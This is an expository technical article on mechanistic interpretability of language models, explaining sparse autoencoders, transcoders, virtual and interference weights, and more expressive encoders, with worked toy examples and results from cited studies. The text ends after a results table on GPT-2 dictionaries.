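# Expressive Feature Dictionaries and Circuit Tracing in Language Models

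## Features, dictionaries and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. In language models, much of the work begins by splitting the model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that each ideally stand for one recognisable concept, such as an apostrophe in a contraction or the basketball player Michael Jordan. The full set of learned features is a *dictionary*, which lists what the model represents as it processes a text. To explain how the model reaches a particular output, researchers look for a *circuit*, the set of linked parts that leads from the input to that output.

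Improving a feature dictionary can set back circuit tracing. Researchers usually consider a dictionary better when it captures more of the model's activity while keeping few features active at a time. They can achieve this with, for example, stronger methods of detecting features or features that span many layers of the model. But these changes can make it harder to find out why a feature became active. Worse, they can produce a tidy but incorrect causal account of the model.

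### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector starts a running total called the *residual stream*, which the model keeps separately for each token position. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken the stream to a shared memory, since each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to what is already there. The model converts the stream's final state into *logits*, one score for each possible next token.

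Each layer has two blocks. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for "plays" can pick up something from "Jordan" earlier in the sentence. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the *neurons*. A common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ computes

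$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer. (The equations leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) It follows that the stream at any depth is a plain sum of the original token vector and everything the attention and MLP blocks have added since. Sums are convenient for anyone tracing causes, because they split into contributions. The nonlinear step inside the MLP does not split in this way. A ReLU neuron that receives 2 from one source and −3 from another puts out nothing; remove the second source and it puts out 2. How much the first source matters depends on what else arrives.

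### More concepts than neurons

Researchers use feature dictionaries because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's explainer *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features, each either absent (0) or present (1), share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. When $h$ is 1, the first feature is present, and when $h$ is −1, the second is. The scheme fails only when both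 are present, since $h$ is then 0 and both seem absent. If each feature appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear together on one input in ten thousand. Sharing therefore causes few errors as long as features are rare. It also needs a nonlinear readout, because a linear one never accounts for more than half of the variance in either feature, however rare they are.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and Shi and colleagues explain why. If two features are each represented by their own neuron, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but the feature directions stay perpendicular and do not overlap. There is also evidence that some concepts are not single directions. In some models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle.

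### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose, all the same, that an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to learn the stock. Given an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the *encoder*. It produces one number $z_j$ for each feature, the feature's activation, and for most features that number is zero. The second is the *decoder*, which multiplies each active feature's direction $d_j$ by its activation and adds up the results to rebuild $x$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise, on average over a large body of text,

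$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j .$$

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses its weight $\lambda$.

A dictionary of three features in two dimensions illustrates this. Its directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$, which point 120 degrees apart. The encoder uses the same three directions, with all biases zero and $\lambda = 0.1$.

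- **One feature present.** The first feature has strength 2, so $x = (2, 0)$. The encoder's overlaps with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. The code is $z = (2, 0, 0)$, the reconstruction is exact, and the loss is just the penalty, 0.20.
- **Two features present.** The first has strength 2 and the second strength 1, so $x = (1.5, 0.87)$. The overlaps are now 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The code is $z = (1.5, 0, 0)$: the second feature has vanished, and the first is a quarter too weak. The reconstruction error is 0.75 and the loss 0.90.
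- **All three equally present.** The directions cancel and $x = (0, 0)$, exactly as if no feature were there. No decoder of any kind can tell the two cases apart.

In the middle case, the correct code, $(2, 1, 0)$, would have had a loss of only 0.30, so the dictionary was adequate and the error came from the encoder. Different encoder weights would encode this pair correctly, but no single linear step followed by a ReLU can do so for all three pairs at every strength.

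The L1 penalty also pushes activations below their true size, an effect called shrinkage. In the first case of the example, an activation of 1.95 instead of 2 lowers the loss from 0.200 to 0.1975. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active features directly, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Many later SAEs avoid the L1 penalty. The TopK design, for instance, keeps the $k$ largest encoder values and sets the rest to zero.

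The average number of features active per token is the dictionary's *L0*. In the first two cases above it is 1. Researchers generally report L0 together with reconstruction error, because either one is easy to improve at the expense of the other. To make errors comparable between models they often convert them to *explained variance*,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2},$$

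which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

### What the dictionaries turned out to contain

The method became established in 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The resulting features were easier to describe than neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods, though this advantage shrank in later layers. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's abstract of that paper, the SAE decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Within a year, Anthropic had a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, though Shi and colleagues report that only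 about 12 million were ever active.

Researchers have since become less enthusiastic about SAEs. Barez and colleagues report that when an SAE is retrained on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features reappear. Some features also have unexpected gaps. For example, a feature for words starting with "s" may not activate on "short" because a narrower feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. The survey recommends treating an SAE's features as one workable decomposition among several.

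An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding most of the directions that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK found 43% of the true directions, while the other three found only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most frequent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the directions could be recovered in at least this easier setting. The other three designs recovered almost none, despite respectable reconstruction scores.

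The same researchers then trained SAEs on real models with part of each SAE fixed at, or held close to, random values. These SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on how well a written description predicts a feature's activity (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). The result is a little weaker than it looks because one of the three variants left considerable room for learning. Each decoder direction in that variant had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction, a high value in a space of over two thousand dimensions. Even so, the result means that a high score on the standard tests is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own units.

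### From features to circuits

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's full graph of computations, with components or features as nodes and the flows of information between them as edges. One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences. Given "A B C A B", many models predict "C", and researchers have traced how a small two-layer model does this. Each attention block has several *heads*, which differ in how they attend to earlier tokens. One head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "C" contains information about "B". At the final "B", a head in the second layer uses that information to locate "C" and raises the score of "C" as the next token.

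After finding a plausible circuit, researchers must check it by intervening on the model. *Ablation* means switching a feature off and running the rest of the model to see what changes. *Steering* means setting a feature to a chosen strength. With the toy dictionary above, ablating the first feature turns the activation $(2, 0)$ into $(0, 0)$, and steering it to 5 gives $(5, 0)$. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit carries activations from another input. Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

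Studying a feature means finding out what text activates it, how it affects the model's output, and which earlier features cause it to activate. Cunningham and colleagues investigated all three in 2023. One of their features was active almost only on apostrophes, and only on some of those, since other features covered the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". Ablating it mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as one would hope for a feature that helps to write "let's". To study causes, they chose a different feature in layer 5, which is active inside parentheses and predicts the closing one, and searched the earlier layers for the features that activate it.

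The tokens on which a feature is active often do not show what makes it active. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in the model Gemma-2-2B that is active on references to things the text has already mentioned. The token itself could be almost any name. The feature is active because of the earlier mention, which reaches that position through attention and which a list of highlighted tokens leaves out. Language models that have to describe features from such lists tend to produce phrases like "variety of words on variety of topics".

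A good description of a feature does not show that the model uses it. To distinguish such claims, Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The lowest level is the claim that the activations carry some information about a concept. A higher level is functional substitution, where the model behaves as before when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The highest level, *mechanistic faithfulness*, requires an account to predict the results of interventions not used to build it. A replacement can pass the substitution test and fail this one, because it may reach the right output by different steps.

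### Two open issues

The first issue is whether more expressive features stay traceable. A standard encoder applies one linear map to the residual stream before its ReLU. Because the stream is a sum that includes the earlier blocks' outputs, one can in principle calculate how much each block contributed to the ReLU's input. An encoder with more steps might detect the feature missed in the toy example, but that simple sum would no longer explain its output. Crosscoders, dictionaries whose features span several layers, avoid repeating the same feature at every layer, but they can obscure where in the model the computation happened. Even ordinary SAE features are hard to connect across an MLP because the strength of the connection depends on the input. Transcoders, sparse networks that replace the MLP, are the main attempt to fix that.

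The second question is whether anyone needs the tracing. Describing a feature from the texts that activate it takes far less work, and people can check the description against new texts, then ablate or steer the feature to see whether the effect fits. That may well be enough for some purposes, but it doesn't always show what activates the feature. For example, a feature that is active on the apostrophe in "the dog's" might respond to the apostrophe alone, or it might depend on an earlier feature that had already marked the phrase as a possessive. If the apostrophe and the earlier feature always occur together in the texts examined, the activating texts are the same in both cases. Ablating the feature would not distinguish the cases either, since that changes only later computation.

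## What it takes to trace a feature

To trace a feature, researchers work out how much each earlier feature contributed to its activation, and how much it contributes in turn to later features and to the output. With an ordinary encoder, both calculations start from the number that enters the ReLU, called the feature's *pre-activation*. For feature $j$ it is

$$p_j = e_j \cdot x + b_j,$$

where $e_j$ is the feature's encoder direction, $b_j$ its bias, and $x$ the vector that the encoder takes from the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, $p_j$ splits into one contribution from each earlier block. A feature is traceable *upstream* to the extent that these contributions split again, into amounts due to individual earlier features, with little left over. It is traceable *downstream* to the extent that the same arithmetic gives the amount it adds to each later pre-activation and to each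 logit.

Some links between features hold on only one prompt. If feature $i$ added 2.1 to the pre-activation of feature $j$, that describes a single input. It is much more useful to have a rule for all inputs, such as "feature $i$ adds 0.7 to the pre-activation of feature $j$ for every unit of its own activation." *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with surnames. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. From that prompt alone, we can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether there are prompts where the Polish feature is active and the later one isn't.

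### Why the MLP gets in the way

When an MLP lies between two SAE features, researchers can usually get only the single-prompt kind of link. An SAE feature's direction generally mixes a great many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Two ReLU neurons are enough to show the problem. Say that each unit of the earlier feature's activation adds 2 to the first neuron's input and 1 to the second's. Each unit of the first neuron's output raises the later feature's pre-activation by 1, and each unit of the second's lowers it by 3. The effect of slightly increasing the earlier feature then depends on which neurons the rest of the input has already switched on:

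- both neurons active: $2 - 3 = -1$
- only the first active: $+2$
- only the second active: $-3$
- neither active: $0$

The same feature promotes the later one on some prompts and suppresses it on others. If the four cases are equally common, the average effect is −0.5, which is wrong for all four.

In general, if $y$ is the MLP's output, the link on a given input is

$$z_i\,\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i} = z_i\,\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}.$$

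The activation $z_i$ varies with the input, but the last factor does too, so dividing out $z_i$ does not leave a fixed strength.

### Measuring links prompt by prompt

One response is to keep the SAEs and accept links that hold only for the inputs studied. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) did this for Pythia-70M, with SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer. It treated each SAE feature as a node in the model's computation. The part of an activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, 1 to 15% of the variance, became an *error node*, so the features and the error node together added up to the full activation.

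To measure a node's importance, they compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The node's *indirect effect* is the change in $m$ when the model processes the first input but the node takes the value it has on the second:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

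Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node. A faster estimate multiplies the change in the node by the slope of $m$ at the clean input, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes together. The estimate can fail when there is a nonlinearity between the node and $m$. If $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and $a$ goes from 0 to 4, the true effect is 3, but the estimate is 0 because the slope at 0 is 0. Averaging the slope over ten evenly spaced points along the way gives an estimate of 3.2. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate for most nodes but too low in the earliest layers, and used the averaged version.

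They then kept only the nodes and links with large estimated effects. To score the resulting circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every node averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model.

On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas the same procedure needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because a single error node stands for an entire vector of unexplained activity. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a direct comparison with neurons unfair. When they removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance fell severely.

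Shi and colleagues add that the circuits the researchers actually interpreted reach a faithfulness of only 0.21. The original paper gives that number for one circuit, which handles agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like…", so the circuit accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour. The researchers set a high threshold to limit how many features they had to label, which left 86 nodes. This result seems inconsistent with the claim about fewer than 100 nodes, although that claim seems to describe an average over four sentence types, and this type may be harder than most. The 86-node circuit is easy to understand. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundary of the clause and help carry that information past it, and a last group promotes the matching verb form.

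A circuit made of neurons instead of features doesn't always need 1,500 of them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, a larger model. The paper describes the circuit as incomplete, since other neurons and at least one other head also carry the signal. It was built to show one route by which the subject's number reaches the verb, so it can't be compared directly with a circuit scored on overall performance. Still, its size suggests that the 15-to-1 ratio depends a good deal on the method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also claims in its title that circuits made of neurons can be small.

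### Replacing the MLP

The other response is to replace the part of the model that causes the trouble. A *transcoder* has the same form as an SAE, but researchers train it to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Dunefsky and colleagues keep the SAE's loss, L1 penalty included, and change only the target, so that the transcoder's output

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

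has to match $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ instead of $x$.

*Per-layer transcoders* (PLTs) are a set of transcoders, one for each layer, whose features write only to the output of that layer's MLP. Cross-layer transcoders let features write to later layers as well.

The formula for a link follows in three steps. The input $x$ to a later encoder contains the output of the earlier MLP as one term of a sum, so that MLP contributes $e_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x_\ell)$ to the pre-activation $p_j$, where $x_\ell$ is the earlier MLP's own input. If the transcoder is a good approximation, one can put its output in place of the MLP's. And since that output is a weighted sum of decoder directions, the contribution splits by feature:

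$$e_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x_\ell) \approx \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j) + \text{constant}.$$

Feature $i$ therefore contributes its activation multiplied by the *virtual weight* $V_{ij} = d_i \cdot e_j$. The virtual weight depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input.

For example, let the earlier feature have decoder $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the later one encoder $(0.5, 0.5, 0.1)$. The virtual weight is $0.30 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.7$. If the earlier feature's activation is 3, it contributes $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$, and on another prompt, where its activation is 1, it contributes 0.7. The neurons that made the SAE link change sign are still in the model, but the transcoder's encoder stands in for them, and the link begins after the encoder. The same calculation gives a feature's direct effect on a token's logit, with the token's output vector in place of the later feature's encoder.

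A contribution of 2.1 does not guarantee that the later feature is active. If that feature's bias is −1 and everything else contributes −1.5, the pre-activation is −0.4 and the ReLU returns zero. Shi and colleagues also stress that the virtual weight belongs to the transcoder. It describes the original model only as far as the transcoder matches the MLP, and the derivation gives no bound on how approximation errors affect the contributions. Layer normalisation, a smaller complication, rescales the stream by an amount that varies by token. Researchers deal with this by holding the scale at its observed value.

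### Links through attention

So far both features sit at the same token position. To reach a later position, a feature's contribution has to pass through an attention head. The head multiplies the vector at the earlier position $s$ by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, which determines what information it copies, and by an attention weight $\alpha_{ts}$, which determines how much of it arrives at position $t$. Dunefsky and colleagues derive the head's contribution to a later feature, and for a single earlier feature it comes to

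$$z_i \; \alpha_{ts} \; \big(e_j \cdot W_{OV}\, d_i\big).$$

For the two features from before, suppose the head halves the first coordinate and discards the other two. The decoder $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ becomes $(0.3, 0, 0)$, and its dot product with the encoder is 0.15. With an activation of 3 and an attention weight of 0.5, the contribution is 0.225. If the activation is the same on another prompt but the attention weight is 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.045.

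The factor of 0.15 is fixed, like any virtual weight, but the attention weight depends on the features at both positions in a highly nonlinear way. Researchers treat the attention weight as given, so they can trace which information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. A feature that matters because it redirects attention will therefore seem to have little effect.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) distinguishes three routes by which one feature can contribute to another. The contribution can travel straight along the residual stream, pass through attention heads, or act through other features in between. Only the direct contribution is just a virtual weight times an activation. To recover the indirect routes, Dunefsky and colleagues start from the feature they want to explain, find its largest contributors, then the largest contributors to those, and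 so on, discarding the weaker paths at each step.

### Trying it on GPT-2

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether this works on features nobody had studied. They picked nine features at random from a transcoder in GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each one responds to without reading any text that activates it. They could compute contributions on a prompt but not look at its tokens. They could also multiply a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to see which tokens would directly increase the feature's activation.

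They describe one case at length. The feature was active on token 37 of a hidden prompt. The features that contributed to it at that position were for semicolons. They also found a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967 at token 36, one for surnames at token 35, and one for an opening parenthesis at token 31. They guessed that the feature they were tracing responds to semicolons inside academic citations. When they looked at the texts, they found that the prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

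The result is impressive, but first-layer features mostly respond to single tokens, so knowing which of them are active comes close to reading the prompt. For this reason, the researchers deliberately avoided using that information in six of the studies. Nine features is also a small sample, and they call for more systematic analysis.

In their other test, Dunefsky and colleagues used a circuit that earlier researchers had analysed. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to complete the year with a number above 37, and one MLP late in the model is responsible for much of this behaviour. They ranked that MLP's neurons, and separately the features of its transcoder, by how much their activations varied over 100 such prompts. They then kept the few highest-ranked units and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features preserved more of the behaviour than the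 neurons did, and a handful of features recovered most of it. Each of the most important features is active on years in a certain range and raises the logits of the years that follow.

Performance then dropped sharply when the researchers added the 24th feature. That feature raises all the candidate years about equally, so it doesn't help the model choose between them. Leaving it out restored performance, but the researchers could only know to do that after seeing the drop. They obtained a short, plausible account of most of the computation, but even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

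### Does the transcoder cost anything?

A transcoder would be of little use if its features were harder to understand than an SAE's, or if it approximated the MLP badly. There is fairly good evidence that its features are not harder to understand. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 transcoder features with 50 SAE features from Pythia-410M and judged each from the texts that activated it most, without knowing which kind it was. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to mean much. But 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder features.

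Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a wider gap with automated scoring. One language model described each feature, and a model then used the description to predict which texts activate it. They also tested a *skip transcoder*, which adds a linear map from the MLP's input to its output, so the sparse features need to capture only what the linear map misses. The table gives their results for Pythia-160M. The loss figures measure how much worse Pythia-160M predicts text when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's.

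| Active features per token | Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Correct predictions | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| 32 | Increase in loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| 64 | Correct predictions | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| 64 | Increase in loss | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |

Transcoders' higher scores are encouraging, but Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs also did well on this kind of test, so a good score is only weak evidence that the features are the model's own.

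Accuracy is less settled. In the table, the plain transcoder does more damage than the SAE. Oddly, it does more with 64 active features than with 32, which suggests training was uneven. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders equal to SAEs or better on all three models they tried, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. However, they chose the learning rate using transcoders and then used it for both. Shi and colleagues report that the opposite held in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its developers found transcoders strictly worse than SAEs on the MLP's output in all six layers they compared, and list tuning among the possible reasons.

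The cleanest comparison is in *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which trained SAEs and transcoders on the image generator FLUX.1 with the same architecture and training setup, changing only what the dictionary had to reconstruct. At equal L0, transcoders matched or modestly outperformed SAEs in all six places tested, even though SAEs have the easier task because their input is also their target. This suggests that changing the target need not reduce accuracy, although a diffusion model is very different from a language model.

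For language models, the skip transcoder looks like the better choice on these numbers. On Gemma 2 2B it raised the loss by 0.53%, against 1.60% for the SAE. The linear map doesn't bring back the original problem, because links through it have the same strength on every input. But no feature describes the part of the MLP's work that the map does. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be good for tracing circuits but did not test this.

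### Links that never matter

The fixed virtual weights between pairs of features make a poor wiring diagram of the model because, in practice, most of them are clutter. Millions of features share a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions, so almost every feature's decoder overlaps somewhat with almost every later feature's encoder.

In the earlier example, the decoder $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ had a virtual weight of 0.7 to the feature it was meant to influence. A third feature with encoder $(0, 0.9, 0.4)$ gets a virtual weight of 0.72 from the same decoder. Suppose the first feature is active only in French text and the third only in computer code. The link between them is the stronger of the two, but it has no effect because the features are never active together. Researchers call such links *interference weights*.

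Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the effect in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. When they trained two networks from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. Olah and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, but say that avoiding interference was their main reason for tracing circuits one prompt at a time.

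*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) then reported a clear case in a trained one-layer transformer. After "IN", as in the unfinished word "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model's largest direct virtual weight makes the ending "utions" more likely. That ending never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The weight persists because other paths outweigh it, so it rarely has much effect.

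Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least influence on the model's output raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, in a model whose training loss was about 3.3. Size was a poor way to choose which weights to keep. The largest weights made sense for a feature active on Chinese text, where they pointed to fragments of Chinese characters, but not for one active on the endings of French words, where they pointed to Arabic script.

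#### Averaging over real text

Few researchers can afford such measurements on a large model. A cheaper remedy is to check how often two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a statistic from real text and call the result the *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA):

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\; V_{ij}.$$

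The fraction is the average activation of the earlier feature, with more weight on tokens where the later one is strongly active. If the two are never active on the same token, the fraction is zero and the link disappears. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest raw weights connected it to unrelated concepts. Ranking the links by TWERA removed many of these and kept the sensible ones, including a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

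The correction introduces distortions of its own. Here is one earlier feature with made-up links to five later ones:

| Later feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation of the earlier feature | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| E | −0.90 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes B, which is pure interference. But it now ranks C above D, even though C's link is one eighth as strong, because C and the earlier feature tend to occur together. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values. The error with E is more serious. The earlier feature suppresses E so effectively that the two are never active together, so TWERA gives their link a value of zero, the same as B's.

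Losing inhibition matters because some features depend on it. Turner and colleagues describe one that is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but an opposite contribution through attention mostly cancels them. Attention also responds about equally to line breaks and other whitespace. The feature is selective because negative weights, which a search for only excitatory inputs would miss, keep it inactive on other whitespace.

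TWERA also covers only direct links through the residual stream, and its values depend on the text used for the averages. Another option is to restrict the diagram to one task. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the raw virtual weights among those features made sense without averaging.

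Even a perfect filter might leave too many links to understand in a complete diagram. Turner and colleagues estimate that roughly half of all virtual weights in the one-layer model help at least slightly. Writing out every link had expanded 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, so tens of millions would remain to be understood. The team suspects that the solution is a better set of features, in which fewer links matter. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) takes another approach, training the language model itself with most of its weights at zero. It warns that a circuit built on a learned dictionary may partly reflect the dictionary.

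## More powerful encoders

The standard encoder's single weighted sum makes features easy to trace, but it can miss features that are present. In the toy dictionary with three directions 120 degrees apart, it turned the activation $(1.5, 0.87)$ into the code $(1.5, 0, 0)$ instead of $(2, 1, 0)$.

An *MLP encoder*, which puts a layer of hidden neurons between the stream and the features, can handle this case. For the first feature, two hidden neurons are enough:

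$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1 + 0.58\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + 0.58\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)\big),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the coordinates of the activation. Here that gives $1.5 + 0.58 \times 0.87 = 2$. Formulas of the same kind work for the other two features, and together they find the right code for any one or two features at any strength.

*Iterative sparse coding* has no fixed formula. It keeps the dictionary and searches for the best code for each activation separately. One version, *matching pursuit*, picks the direction that overlaps most with the activation, subtracts that much of it, and repeats the process on what is left:

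1. The first direction overlaps by 1.5. Subtracting it leaves $(0, 0.87)$.
2. The second direction now overlaps by 0.75. Subtracting it leaves $(0.38, 0.22)$.
3. The first direction overlaps again, by 0.38, which brings its total to 1.88.
4. The second overlaps by 0.19, which brings its total to 0.94.

The code is now $(1.88, 0.94, 0)$, and further steps bring it ever closer to $(2, 1, 0)$. Another method, FISTA, adjusts all feature activations at once in small steps that lower the SAE's own loss.

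### The amortisation gap

*Amortised* inference replaces a separate search for every input with one learned formula that takes little compute. The *amortisation gap* is the difference in loss between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. In the toy example, the encoder's code had a loss of 0.90 and the correct one 0.30, so the gap is about 0.60.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a standard encoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU, always has such a gap under certain conditions. Suppose a model stores $N$ concepts in $M < N$ dimensions, with up to $K \geq 2$ present at once, and the concepts are sparse enough for some algorithm to recover them all. The encoder still cannot recover every combination.

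The proof starts with activations that contain a single concept. The pre-activation of that concept's feature must equal the concept's strength, and every other pre-activation must be zero or negative. When two concepts are present, their pre-activations add up. If either concept contributed a negative value to the other's feature, that feature would be too weak, so these contributions must all be zero. The $N$ features must therefore respond independently of one another, which requires $N$ dimensions, but the activation has only $M$.

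This is a worst-case result because it requires exact recovery of every possible combination. O'Neill and colleagues point out that a simple encoder may still do well on most combinations that actually occur.

They measured the gap on artificial data with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, three of them present at a time. Their score matched each learned feature to a true concept and averaged the correlations. When the encoders could learn from the true codes, the widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. When the methods had the true dictionary but not the codes, optimising the SAE's code further for each input gave the best results. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the others. In that setting, the MLP encoder was only slightly better than the SAE at finding codes, although its dictionary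 was about 10% better. A larger test, with 1,000 concepts in 200 dimensions, showed a somewhat wider gap but covered only the case where the true codes were available for training.

### The test on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three dictionaries, each with 16,896 features, on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens of web text. The first was an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty, the second had an MLP encoder with 8,448 hidden neurons, and the third used 100 steps of iterative sparse coding per batch.

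They scored 500 random features from each dictionary with the same kind of automated test that Paulo and colleagues used for transcoders. GPT-4o described each feature from its ten most strongly activating tokens and the output tokens it promoted or suppressed most. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the description to predict whether the feature would activate on each of at least ten new examples. The F1 score combines the share of its positive predictions that were correct with the share of activating examples it identified.

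| | SAE | MLP encoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Active features per token | 35.7 | 31.1 | about 18.6 |
| Features that were never active | 11% | 22% | none |
| Median F1 | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

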